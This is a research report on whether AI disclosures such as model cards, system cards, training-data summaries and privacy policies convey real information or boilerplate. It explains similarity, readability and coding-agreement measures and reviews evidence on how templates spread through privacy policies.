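# Do AI transparency notices and model disclosures carry real information or recycled boilerplate?

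## What AI disclosures are and what would make one informative

An AI disclosure is any text that a company publishes to tell outsiders about an AI system, its data, its risks or its use. Examples include a chatbot's privacy policy, a long technical report on a new model and a short notice to job applicants. Companies publish some disclosures by choice and others because a law requires them. California and the European Union have both added requirements since 2024.

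A disclosure can satisfy the law even if readers learn nothing about the company from it. Researchers can test whether this is true of AI disclosures, using methods that come mostly from older research on privacy policies, standard-form contracts and product labels.

### The documents

A privacy policy describes what personal data a service collects, why, and with whom the company shares it. The company's lawyers usually write it, for users and for the regulators who may later hold the company to it. The duty to have one has little to do with AI. In *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, a study of American banks, Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025) note that California's consumer privacy statute requires commercial websites and online services in general to post a policy, and the EU's data protection regulation requires organisations to explain why they collect personal data. An AI service's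 policy is also the usual place for the company to state whether it trains models on what users type.

A model card is a structured document about a single trained model, in a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists the usual contents: intended uses and predictable misuses, performance for different groups and settings, descriptions of the training and evaluation data, and caveats. The developer writes the card, but organisations that sent comments to NTIA had different readers in mind. Hugging Face was thinking of a model's prospective users, the Association for Computing Machinery of experts, and Mozilla of regulators at the start of an investigation. Developers were publishing model cards voluntarily when NTIA wrote.

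System cards began as a broader version of model cards. Meta used the name in 2022 for an account of how several models work together on a task such as ranking posts. Developers of large language models now use it for the longer report they publish with a new model, which mainly covers its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The technical detail in these reports suits researchers and regulators better than ordinary users. Publishing them was also voluntary, but California's SB 53 now requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card or model card with the required contents, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

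Training-data summaries are developers' public descriptions of the data used to train a model. California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act both require them. Lawmakers wanted the summaries to address several concerns, including consumers' worries about personal data and authors' worries about copyright. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the least disclosure that would address each concern and finds that the required text often falls short. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book needs some way to query the dataset for it. A statement that the data include copyrighted works does not answer her question, and no current policy requires developers to allow such queries.

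Notices to people assessed by an AI tool are written by the employer or lender that uses it, for a reader with a stake in one decision. The employer or lender may know much less about the tool than its developer does. New York City requires such notices for certain hiring tools; elsewhere the duty depends on the place and the kind of decision. At a minimum, a notice about a tool can disclose what NTIA calls "the fact of its use". Organisations often resist disclosing more, arguing that details would expose trade secrets or help applicants game the tool. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reply that these worries can also mask self-serving behaviour by the decision-maker. They would tie the duty to disclose to how accurate the tool's proxies are and how its errors are distributed.

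Finally, companies with publicly traded shares in the United States describe AI risks in their annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Management and its lawyers write these statements for investors. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky. The rule has no special heading for AI, but a company must cover AI if it is one of those factors.

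### Boilerplate and standardisation

Item 105 also comes close to an official definition of boilerplate. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the SEC discourages companies from presenting risks that "could apply generically to any registrant", and it requires those that do to put them last, under the caption "General Risk Factors". In this report, boilerplate likewise means text that could appear unchanged in another company's document and so conveys nothing particular about the company that published it.

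SEC chairman Paul Atkins said companies write boilerplate because they need to list nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against later lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* describes one of his ideas, a shared repository of common hazards outside company filings that companies could refer to instead of repeating the stock passages.

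Standardisation means that many companies use the same headings, questions or definitions, which can make their answers easier to compare. American bank privacy notices are an example from outside AI. Federal law requires banks to give customers a notice, and most follow a two-page model form whose table lists up to seven fixed purposes for sharing data, with a yes or no beside each. The table's wording is nearly the same everywhere, but the answers differ. Xian and colleagues found that 43.9% of 2,002 banks shared customer data with other financial companies for joint marketing. A measure of copied text would rate these notices as almost identical, yet a customer could use them to see within seconds whether two banks share data for different purposes.

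Original wording can also be boilerplate. Meta's model card for its first LLaMA language model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one filtered web collection and 4.5% from GitHub. For LLaMA 2, NTIA notes, the company wrote only of a "new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excluded data from Meta's own products and services. Meta could have written this without copying anyone. The exclusion is a real commitment, but the rest of the description would fit most of Meta's competitors. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave a similar account, citing publicly available and licensed data, and declined to give more detail. A sentence that two companies share word for word need not be boilerplate if most of their rivals could not truthfully publish it.

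Disclosures with the same headings can still be hard to compare. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, examines the reports that social media companies publish on content removal and government requests. The companies' reports have broadly the same sections, but for years each company chose which figures to include and how to calculate them, so it could report what suited it. The EU then specified indicators. Under the new rules, X reported more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English and at most two each for Dutch, Italian and Polish, a comparison that a company would probably not volunteer.

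### Three tests, with numbers

To judge whether a disclosure is informative, we can ask whether its text differs from other companies' disclosures, whether it accurately describes the system, and whether it changes what a reader knows or does.

Information theory helps to show how the questions about difference and accuracy fit together. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If a share *p* of companies truthfully answers yes and the rest truthfully answer no, one company's answer carries on average

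H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about which kind of company the reader faces.

If every AI company publishes the sentence "we take safety seriously", the probability *p* that a given company says it is 1, and the sentence carries 0 bits of information about that company. It might still teach a newcomer something about the industry as a whole. If half of all AI services train on users' conversations and each service truthfully states whether it does, each statement carries 1 bit. If nine services in ten gave the same answer, the average would drop to 0.47 bits, because a reader could usually guess the answer. The common answer would carry about 0.15 bits and the rare one about 3.3.

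Banks' answers vary much more on some rows of the bank form than on others. If the answers are true, the row on joint marketing carries about 0.99 bits of information, because banks split almost evenly between yes and no. Only 3.2% of banks shared data with unrelated companies for those companies' own marketing, so that row carries about 0.2 bits on average, though a customer whose bank answers yes learns a good deal.

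Errors quickly reduce these figures. In the even split, if one statement in five is wrong, equally often in either direction, a reader who finds "we do not train on your conversations" can be only 80% sure that it is true. The remaining uncertainty is H(0.2), or 0.72 bits, so the statement supplies 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. A 20% error rate removes nearly three quarters of the information, and a 50% rate removes all of it. Yet the texts would look the same in every case, half of them yes and half no. Difference between texts is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and a study that compares only wording can set an upper limit on what readers could learn about a company. The calculation also assumes that readers know the error rate and discount for it, whereas anyone who trusts the statements fully will be confident and wrong one time in five.

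Mismatches on this scale also occur outside AI. Shen and colleagues note that when the US Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled foods in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, despite highly standardised labels. Among the banks with several privacy policies, 55.2% said on the federal form that they did not share data with third parties for marketing, but disclosed such sharing in another policy. The two statements do not necessarily contradict each other legally, because the form covers only information tied to financial products, while the other policies include website and app data. But a customer who read only the form would wrongly conclude that the bank did no such sharing.

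Even a distinctive and accurate disclosure doesn't inform people who never open it or can't understand it. Since 1983, American employers have had to give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) report in *Full Disclosure* that, in one study, workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained.

### The dispute over mandated disclosure

People have long disagreed about how often legally required disclosures change anything for their readers, and most of the evidence concerns loans, medicine, food and pollution.

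Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, conclude that mandated disclosure "chronically fails" and that its costs generally far exceed its benefits even where it seems to succeed. The two law professors found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, then surveyed the empirical literature on whether such rules work. They attribute the failure partly to bad drafting and partly to the number of steps that must all succeed: lawmakers must pick the right information, companies must assemble and convey it, and people must read, understand and apply it to an unfamiliar decision that many of them would rather not make. They add that a disclosure rule can displace better regulation. Critics sometimes overlook the limits of their claim. They do not deny that information can help people decide, and they object specifically to the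 standard package of information that a lawmaker orders one party to give another. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, was blunter, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Fung and colleagues started out as sceptics too. After examining eighteen policies, fifteen in the United States and three international, they called themselves pragmatists, because some of the policies were costly failures and others clearly worked. They trace success through an "action cycle" in which a company discloses information, users factor it into their decisions, and the company notices their changed behaviour and responds in a way that serves the policy's aim. Users take information in when it helps with a goal they already hold, fits the time and place of their decision, and is comprehensible. The hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows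 meet these conditions well, since a diner sees an A or a C at the door and can walk on. The chemical data sheets meet them poorly, because they are hard to read and a worker who does understand one may have no practical way to change jobs or persuade a manager to change chemicals.

Fung and colleagues also describe transparency policies as frequently ineffective or counterproductive, but they blame poor design, while Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame disclosure itself. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view seems too sweeping. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* faults them for ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work, and the success of restaurant grades is hard to explain if failure is inherent. Disclosure can also work without relying on ordinary readers. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites chemical companies that cut toxic pollution once they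 had to disclose it, before the public or the press had reacted. It also stresses the role of third parties, such as consumer groups, that turn complex data into something people can use.

The same authors accept that disclosure is the wrong tool where no agreed metrics exist, where nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or where the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. Much AI disclosure takes place under these conditions. NTIA found no common format for model documentation in 2024, and Shen and colleagues judge that government agencies have few if any AI experts to check what developers publish about their data. They would write training-data summaries for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who could interpret them for everyone else. A hiring notice, by contrast, reaches a specific person at the moment of a decision, but an applicant who needs the job may have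 as little freedom to act on it as the worker with the data sheet.

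## How copied, vague and hard-to-read text is measured

Most measures of copying, vagueness and reading difficulty work by counting words, so a computer can apply them to far more documents than any team of lawyers could read. But they cannot show whether a statement is true, and some barely distinguish a statement from its opposite. To find out what a document commits a company to, researchers need people or language models to read its clauses and record what they mean.

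### From web page to comparable text

Companies usually overwrite a policy when they revise it, so researchers look for old versions in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of saved web pages. For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used it to track the policies of companies that offer chatbots and similar services. They found the earlier addresses of policies that had moved, such as OpenAI's, then downloaded the saved copies and kept the first copy of each distinct version. Each copy is dated to the day the archive saved it, which may be some time after the company published the text.

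Tao and colleagues left out Google's and Meta's general privacy policies because each covers the whole business, much of which has nothing to do with AI. They collected the two companies' AI-specific supplements instead.

In *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021) started from 5.2 million archived homepages and obtained a policy from about a quarter of them. To see whether their software was at fault, they checked by hand 100 random failures of each common kind. Only 4 of the 100 homepages where the software had found no policy link had one, and they estimated that the software missed policies for about 2% of all homepages. After cleaning, 37.2% of the archived homepages of the thousand most popular sites yielded a policy, compared with 9.6% for sites outside the top million, so averages from such a collection lean towards large companies.

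Next the researchers remove menus, footers, banners and similar page elements. Computer scientists also call this material "boilerplate", so "boilerplate removal" in a paper usually means deleting navigation links rather than stock legal clauses. If this material stays in, two sites with the same web design can look like copies of each other. Deleting too much may be worse. Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li found in *Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale* that two common extraction tools often returned nothing for tables. American bank notices put their yes and no answers in a table, so such a tool could lose the answers that differ between banks and keep only the wording they share.

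Software then splits the remaining text into sentences or overlapping word sequences and compares them with those of another document. Researchers choose the similarity score above which two texts count as related, and read a sample of the results to check whether that threshold sorts them correctly.

### Comparing the wording

Three invented sentences show how the methods behave:

- A: "We train our models on publicly available data, licensed data and synthetic data."
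- B: "We train our models on publicly available data, partner data and synthetic data."
- C: "We do not train our models on publicly available data, licensed data and synthetic data."

B changes one source of data. C denies what A asserts.

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct word sequences that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. A contains eleven three-word sequences, such as "we train our" and "train our models". B replaces "licensed", which changes the three sequences containing that word, so A and B share eight sequences and each has three of its own. Their score is 8/14, or 0.57. C inserts "do not", which breaks only one of A's sequences, "we train our", and creates three new ones. A and C therefore share ten of fourteen sequences, for a score of 0.71.

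By this measure, the sentence with the opposite meaning is the closer copy. That is reasonable for detecting copying, since whoever wrote C very likely started from A. But the score doesn't show whether two companies do the same thing, because overlap does not measure meaning. Two notices with a high score can still differ on the one point a user cares about, and the score can be low when two lawyers describe the same practice in their own words.

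Jaccard similarity ignores where a word sequence occurs, so it still detects a copied passage after someone has moved it to another part of the document. In *Privacy at Scale*, Srinath, Wilson and Giles (2020) used three-word sequences to compare 10 million pairs of website policies. They also used Simhash, a faster method that condenses each document into a 64-bit fingerprint, so that similar documents have fingerprints that differ in only a few bits. They used it to remove near-identical policies within a single website, such as the same English text on several countries' versions of the site, because these could be mistaken for copying between companies.

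The measure works poorly on documents of unequal length. If a company copies another's entire 300-word notice into a 3,000-word policy, the score is only about 0.10, because the notice has 298 sequences and the policy has 2,998. Dividing the number of shared sequences by the number in the shorter text gives 1, which better reflects that the whole notice was copied. Changed company names distort the score less, because each one breaks at most three sequences. When Amos and colleagues searched for common phrases, they dealt with this by replacing names, numbers and addresses with placeholders.

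Sentence alignment is better suited to tracking one document over time. Tao and colleagues first set aside sentences that were identical in a policy's old and new versions. They then paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar unused new one, using Python's SequenceMatcher. Its score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both sentences. They counted a pair scoring above 0.5 as a modification, an old sentence without such a match as a deletion, and a leftover new sentence as an addition. A and C score 0.96 and A and B score 0.92, so this measure also ranks A and C as more similar, even though A and B are closer in meaning. This matters less here because the score is used only to find edits, which a person then reads. The method is less reliable when a company splits one sentence into two or rewrites a whole section, since an edit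 can then look like a deletion and several additions.

Weighted word counts discard word order altogether. In the usual scheme, TF-IDF, a word's weight is the number of times it occurs in a document multiplied by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document has a weight of log 1, or zero, while a rare one such as "biometric" counts heavily. Each document becomes a list of weights, and the cosine similarity of documents *a* and *b* is

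cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 when both documents use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common. With plain counts, A scores 0.95 against both B and C. Weighting would usually raise the score for A and C, because "do" and "not" occur in nearly every policy and so get almost no weight. The method also gives a score of 1 to "we share data with partners, not advertisers" and "we share data with advertisers, not partners". It is useful because it can detect a common template even after a company has reordered the paragraphs and edited many of the sentences.

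Researchers have interpreted high cosine similarity between privacy policies differently. *Quality Assessment of Online Automated Privacy Policy Generators* (2020) studied tools that build a policy from stock clauses based on the user's answers to a questionnaire. It compared their output with the real policies of Facebook and the games company Niantic, and treated high similarity as a sign of quality. In *Is It a Trap?* (2023), Pan, Zhang and colleagues treated high similarity between an app's policy and a generator's output as evidence that the developer had used the generator.

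Embeddings come closest to comparing meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers and is trained to give texts on related subjects similar lists. Researchers again compare these lists by cosine similarity. This method can match "we delete your chats after a month" with "our systems erase conversations within 30 days", although the two have no words in common. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (2025), a study of Swiss privacy law, applied an OpenAI embedding model to German-language policies and found that policies from the same generator formed distinct but imperfect clusters. Some imperfection is expected because a generator produces different text for different data practices and its clauses change between versions.

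Negation remains a weak point for embedding models. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get highly similar embeddings, and it raises the same concern about hedged statements. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose embedding models failed a simple three-sentence test in which they should have placed the first sentence much closer to the second than to the third. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested two models that match sound recordings with written descriptions and found that a negated description lay at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase with the same meaning. An embedding model therefore can't be assumed to separate A from C unless it has been tested on such pairs.

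### Choosing and checking a threshold

The right threshold depends on the question. Tao and colleagues wanted to decide whether a new sentence was an edited version of an old one, and they chose 0.5 after a pilot study. Amos and colleagues wanted to count significant updates to whole policies, so they ignored any revision that left two versions more than 95% similar. That rule excludes typo corrections, but it would also exclude adding "do not" to a 1,500-word policy, because the two versions would still be more than 99% similar.

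Pan and colleagues set their similarity threshold using policies whose origin they already knew. Some generators leave a fingerprint in their output, such as a web address or the phrase "iubenda hosts this content". The researchers compared 100 fingerprinted policies with policies they had generated themselves, and chose a cosine similarity of 0.75 as the threshold. In the full collection, the similarity test found 2,042 of the 3,066 fingerprinted policies, or about two thirds. It also flagged many policies without fingerprints, whose developers might have deleted the fingerprint or copied from somewhere else. Pan and colleagues therefore described their combined count as an upper bound on the use of generators.

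### Reading difficulty and hedging

The standard readability formulas need only the numbers of words, sentences and syllables:

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Flesch reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

The grade estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs. Higher reading ease scores mean easier text, and most scores fall between 0 and 100. Scores above 60 indicate plain English, and scores below 30 indicate text best suited to university graduates.

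Sentence A has 13 words and 25 syllables, so its grade is 5.07 + 22.69 − 15.59 = 12.2, roughly the end of high school. Its reading ease, calculated from the same counts, is 30.9, which is close to graduate level. Sentence C adds "do not" to sentence A, which lowers the grade to 11.5 because the two short words reduce the average number of syllables per word.

Readability formulas have some basis in how people read. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, explains that their designers gave readers a passage and a comprehension test, then fitted the formula to the level of readers who reached a set score. That score is 75% correct answers for the Flesch formulas and 100% for the SMOG formula. SMOG therefore tends to give higher grade levels, so researchers have to compare scores from the same formula.

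The software used to calculate readability scores also introduces errors. Wagner tested five Python libraries on 70 passages with known values and found that they counted sentences and syllables differently. Four of the five overestimated the median reading-ease score by more than 5% and underestimated the median grade by about 5%. In most cases, the libraries also ranked policies by difficulty in substantially different orders. At grade 14, a 5% error is 0.7 of a grade, which is more than half the 1.3-grade increase that Amos and colleagues found in the median website policy over about two decades. Comparing studies that used different software could therefore easily mislead.

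Lists and tables can make the formula produce meaningless grades. The hardest policy in Srinath and colleagues' collection has a grade of 83.4, which would mean more than eighty years of schooling. A list of 200 words without a full stop, at 1.7 syllables per word, would get a grade of about 82 if the software read it as one sentence. For this reason, Amos and colleagues removed headings, tables and lists before grading. This gives a more sensible grade, but it covers only the paragraphs.

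Even a correct grade leaves out much of what makes a document hard to read. The formulas don't account for layout, so a clear table doesn't improve the grade. They also leave out length, so a one-page notice and a 200-page system card can have the same grade. Researchers measure length separately, as Wagner did by estimating reading time at 250 words a minute. The formulas don't measure the difficulty of ideas either. "We may keep your data for as long as we need it" has a grade of 1.9, while "We delete conversation transcripts after thirty days" has a grade of 10.7. The second sentence is far more useful to a user but scores worse because its words are longer. A precise account of how a developer removed duplicate documents from its training data would probably score even worse.

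Wagner measured vagueness as the share of sentences that contain at least one word from a published list of adjectives and adverbs that make statements less clear, such as "mainly", "significant" and "predominantly". The software first reduces words to their stems, so some related forms, such as "acceptable" and "acceptably", count as the same word. Tao and colleagues applied the same list to AI companies' policies, and give "might" and "sometimes" as examples.

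This share depends heavily on sentence length. If one word in 25 is a hedge and the hedges fall at random, about 34% of ten-word sentences contain one, compared with 71% of thirty-word sentences. A company could lower its vagueness share just by splitting its sentences, so a study should also report hedges per hundred words, which splitting does not change.

Word lists also misclassify individual sentences. "You may delete your account" grants a permission, and "the model may give wrong answers" is an accurate warning about a system whose output varies. In a system card, "significant" can refer to a statistical test. Meta's phrase "new mix of data from publicly available sources" has no obvious hedge but gives the reader very little information. A high share of listed words is a reason for researchers to read the document, but it doesn't establish that the company is evading anything.

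### Two corrections for AI disclosures

A fair study of AI disclosures should report their similarity both with and without wording that a law or official form supplies. Wagner suggests that privacy policies grew longer partly because companies adopted legalistic language from new regulations. Policies that adopt the same language will resemble one another even if the rest of their text differs. Suppose two notices have 1,000 word sequences each, of which 800 come from the same official form, and they share 20 of the other 200. Their raw Jaccard similarity is 820/1,180, or 0.69, mostly because of the form. Removing the form's wording leaves the text the companies wrote themselves, which has a similarity of 20/380, or 0.05.

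The difficult part of measuring copied text is deciding how much of it the law required. Xie and colleagues reviewed the EU's data protection regulation and nine US state privacy laws and identified 34 distinct clauses that at least one of them calls for. Their list shows which subjects a company had to cover and under which law. But a law that requires a company to state how long it keeps data usually leaves the answer to the company. If twenty companies all write "as long as necessary" under that heading, researchers should remove the heading and keep the answer, because the companies chose that empty wording themselves.

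The second correction is to compare companies that researchers already know behave differently. Two companies with the same practice can truthfully publish the same sentence, so similar text proves little unless the practices behind it differ. Pan and colleagues invented three apps with different practices: a simple one that collected only general personal information, a social app that needed every device permission, and one that also collected sensitive data such as health information. They entered each app into ten policy generators. Because they had set the facts themselves, they could attribute any difference missing from the output to the generator. Only two of the ten had options for all nine groups of permissions that Android classes as dangerous. With the other eight, a developer who answered every question honestly could still get an incomplete policy.

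Checking AI companies' disclosures requires facts from outside the disclosures, such as product settings, contracts, regulators' findings or technical tests. A researcher could use these to establish which companies train on users' conversations, then compare the relevant passages in pairs. If passages from companies with different practices are as similar in content as passages from companies with the same practice, the text does not help readers tell the companies apart. A word-overlap score alone is not enough for this comparison because it would rate "we train" and "we do not train" as almost identical, so someone also has to record what each passage means.

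### Coding what the clauses mean

Researchers call this recording "coding". They write a fixed set of questions with permitted answers, and coders read each document and choose an answer to each question. In *Building a Long Text Privacy Policy Corpus with Multi-Class Labels* (Marotta-Wurgler and Stein, 2025), trained law students answered 64 questions about each of 149 companies' policies, with at least two students per policy. The students also read any document a policy incorporated by reference, because the terms on cookies, for instance, might be in a separate notice. The median policy took 89 minutes. Coding would separate A from C, but it is too slow for collections of a million documents.

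Two coders can agree by luck, so raw agreement overstates reliability. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each answer "not disclosed" for 90% of policies, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, so their agreement is much weaker than 90% suggests. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two coders. Krippendorff's alpha is similar and also handles missing answers. On all three measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

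Agreement between coders depends mostly on how hard the question is. Amos and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.93 when two researchers decided whether a document was a privacy policy. Tao and colleagues reached 0.92 when sorting edits by subject, though they acknowledge that the task was easier because many edits were additions that came in groups. Questions about legal meaning are harder. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein's students agreed on 79% of answers, but the average alpha was only 0.55. Three legal experts independently coded an older, widely used set of 115 policies, and their Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 depending on the subject.

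Marotta-Wurgler and Stein kept the disagreements between coders that many researchers discard as error. They spent ten weeks finding out why coders disagreed and rewrote questions that were confusing or lacked a suitable answer. They argue that the remaining disagreement should mostly reflect ambiguity in the policies. Most of it fell on seven questions, and coders agreed less often when they were less confident. Coder disagreement seems a better test of vagueness than a list of hedging words, because it shows where trained readers cannot agree on what a company has promised. But it requires careful preparation, because a badly written question can cause the same disagreement as a badly written policy.

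Language models can code far more documents than students can. Xie and colleagues gave an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, short segments of policies and asked whether each covered one of their 34 clauses. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds, averaged 0.94 across clauses, with a low of 0.84. For most clauses, half of the test segments contained the clause, but in a real policy very few segments may contain it. If a model finds 94% of real cases and wrongly flags 6% of the other segments, and only one segment in twenty contains the clause, fewer than half of its positive answers will be right.

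Models can also miss clauses. Xie and colleagues found that their model often did so when they gave it a whole policy at once, so they used segments instead. But segments can cut a clause off from a definition or exception elsewhere in the document. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein gave entire policies to commercial models such as GPT-4o, and on some questions the models did worse than random guessing, apparently because they chose "not applicable" or "does not disclose" far too often. Such errors matter especially for AI disclosures, because they would make companies that had disclosed different things all appear to have disclosed nothing. Newer models may well do better. Before relying on a model's answers, researchers should compare them with human coders' answers on a random sample of the same kind of document, and report the errors for each question separately.

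## How templates spread through privacy policies and standard contracts

Privacy policies share a great deal of wording, mostly because developers use the same policy for all their apps, thousands of small websites get their text from a handful of tools, and new laws lead many companies to add the same terms within a few months. Copying between rival companies is harder to document, partly because few researchers have studied how companies produce these texts. *SoK* (Pan, LaChance and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 290 papers on privacy policies and similar documents, and only 32 dealt with producing them. Nearly all the evidence concerns ordinary websites, apps and software, so applying it to AI companies is an inference.

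### Three large collections

Three collections of English-language policies are big enough to show general patterns.

| Collection | Policies | Years | Length in words | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinath and colleagues (PrivaSeer) | 1,005,781, one snapshot | 2019 | mean 1,410 | mean grade 14.4 |
| Amos and colleagues | 1,071,488 dated versions from over 130,000 sites | 1997–2019 | median 876 (2009), 1,522 (2019) | median grade 11.9 (2000), 13.2 (2019) |
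| Wagner | 56,416 distinct texts | 1996–2021 | mean 1,146 (2000), 4,191 (2021) | mean reading ease 37 (2001), 31 (2021) |

To build PrivaSeer, Srinath and colleagues took 3.9 million web addresses that contained "privacy", or both "data" and "protection", from a public archive of crawled pages. They trained a classifier on 1,000 documents that one of them labelled by hand, and kept only the policies they could also reach from a site's homepage. Most of the 10 million pairs of policies they compared had little wording in common. The 64-bit fingerprints in a pair differed by 30.9 bits on average, and unrelated fingerprints would differ by about 32. But thousands of pairs shared whole sentences or paragraphs, and a few policies had several sections that were identical except for the organisation's name.

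Comparing random pairs is a poor way to find templates, so a few thousand matches in 10 million pairs don't show that templates are rare. If 1% of all policies use a certain template, two policies picked at random will both use it only once in 10,000 tries. If a hundred templates each accounted for 0.2% of policies, they would supply a fifth of all policies, but only about 4,000 of the 10 million pairs would match. The PrivaSeer result rules out a single text behind most of the web's policies, but it is compatible with heavy use of many templates that each have a small share.

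The other two collections cover many years, so they show when wording changed. In both, policies grew longer and harder to read. Amos and colleagues say that policies doubled in length, although their medians show a rise of 74%. Wagner's policies are longer throughout, probably because they come mostly from popular sites and because Wagner looked for the full text when a site displayed only a summary. In March 2019, the average policy had 3,599 words in Wagner's collection and 2,178 in that of Amos and colleagues.

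Many sites changed their privacy policies in the first half of 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Amos and colleagues found that policies from that period containing any of 20 phrases associated with the regulation had gained an average of 136 lines since their previous version, compared with 15 for other policies. They also tracked how often particular eight-word phrases occurred and found that shifts in frequency clustered around the same period. When hundreds of sites adopt the same eight words within a few months, the words almost certainly have a common source, but it could be the statute, a law firm's model text or a policy generator.

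Wagner found a similar jump. Policies that began mentioning the GDPR grew by 928 words between March and June 2018, while the rest grew by 159, a change too small to distinguish from chance. When California's consumer privacy law took effect in 2020, policies that began mentioning it grew by 1,104 words, and the others did not grow. Wagner did not test how much of the added text came from the laws.

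### One document for several apps or sites

The highest measured rate of reuse is among virtual reality apps. In *VPVET* (2024), Zhan, Meng and colleagues gathered information on 11,923 apps from ten app stores in autumn 2022. They could obtain a privacy policy for only 3,521 apps. Of these, 1,919 (54.5%) had a policy identical to at least one other app's, and they shared 687 distinct policies between them.

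Most of this duplication was within companies. Typically, a developer used one policy for several of its apps, as Meta's virtual-reality business Oculus did for 19. But the apps often handled data differently. VirZOOM's fitness app, VZfit, asks for precise location and microphone access, while its other app, VZplay, asks for neither but uses hand-tracking data. The two apps share a policy, and a shared policy usually lists everything that any of the developer's apps collects.

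Some large companies linked a virtual-reality app to the privacy policy for their whole business. Qantas and Emirates did this for apps that simulate a flight, so the policies list data such as passport details and beliefs, which the apps have no obvious use for. Such a policy may describe the airline accurately and still tell users almost nothing about the app. A company-wide policy that also covers a chatbot has the same weakness.

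Shared documents can also inflate estimates of copying, because one company's policy may be counted again for every site that links to it. Amos and colleagues found GoDaddy's policy on 7,092 domains and HugeDomains' on 2,275, because these companies fill unused web addresses with placeholder pages that link to their own policy. The researchers removed these pages before their analysis, along with 61,220 policies from sites whose policy had the same web address as another site's.

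The broadest estimate of how often unrelated companies use a common text comes from Android apps. According to *Overcoming Language Barriers*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues attributed at most 20.1% of nearly 50,000 app privacy policies on Google Play to generators. A rough lower bound is about 6%, based on the 3,066 policies with a generator's fingerprint.

### How a vendor's template reaches many companies

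A site owner who uses a policy generator answers its questionnaire but is not supposed to edit the resulting text. Whoever wrote the vendor's clauses therefore chose the headings, order and wording for every customer. *Overcoming Language Barriers* identified 14 generators in use on Swiss and EU websites. None of their vendors publicly mentioned using generative AI to write policies, and the researchers assume that all 14 generators assemble fixed clauses.

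Privacy policy generators often produce identical text in important passages, such as those on users' rights. PrivacyBee, a Swiss service that costs about $70 a year, scans a website to detect which services it uses, yet 88.3% of its policies contain the same paragraph on users' rights, word for word. For the German generator eRecht24, 92.3% of policies contain one identical sentence about the rights to see, correct and delete data. The five most popular generators supplied about three quarters of the policies that named a single generator, so one vendor's decision can affect hundreds of websites.

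Vendors' default settings spread in the same way. SwissAnwalt, the most widely used generator in the study, offered a section on users' rights but left it unticked by default because Swiss law does not require it. Only 46.1% of SwissAnwalt policies mentioned the right to complain to a regulator, compared with 99.7% of policies from its competitor Datenschutzpartner, which the researchers suspect included the right by default. Swiss sites also used German generators, but no EU site in the sample named a Swiss one.

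Large companies are less likely to use a generator, and vendors' influence on their policies has to be inferred. Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, examined the policies of 123 major companies and found separate sections for particular places, such as "California Residents", in 105 of them. California's statute requires certain disclosures but not a separate section for them, so the widespread use of these sections suggests that companies or their advisers copy one another.

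Brackin found that 77 of the companies described at least one practice in specific terms only in a regional section of their policy. For example, a company might disclose to Californians that it sells personal data and tell everyone else that it "may share" information with partners. The count is uncertain because three language models sorted the text using instructions that Brackin had refined on the same policies. It falls to 54 companies when restricted to categories that could be checked against older human coding.

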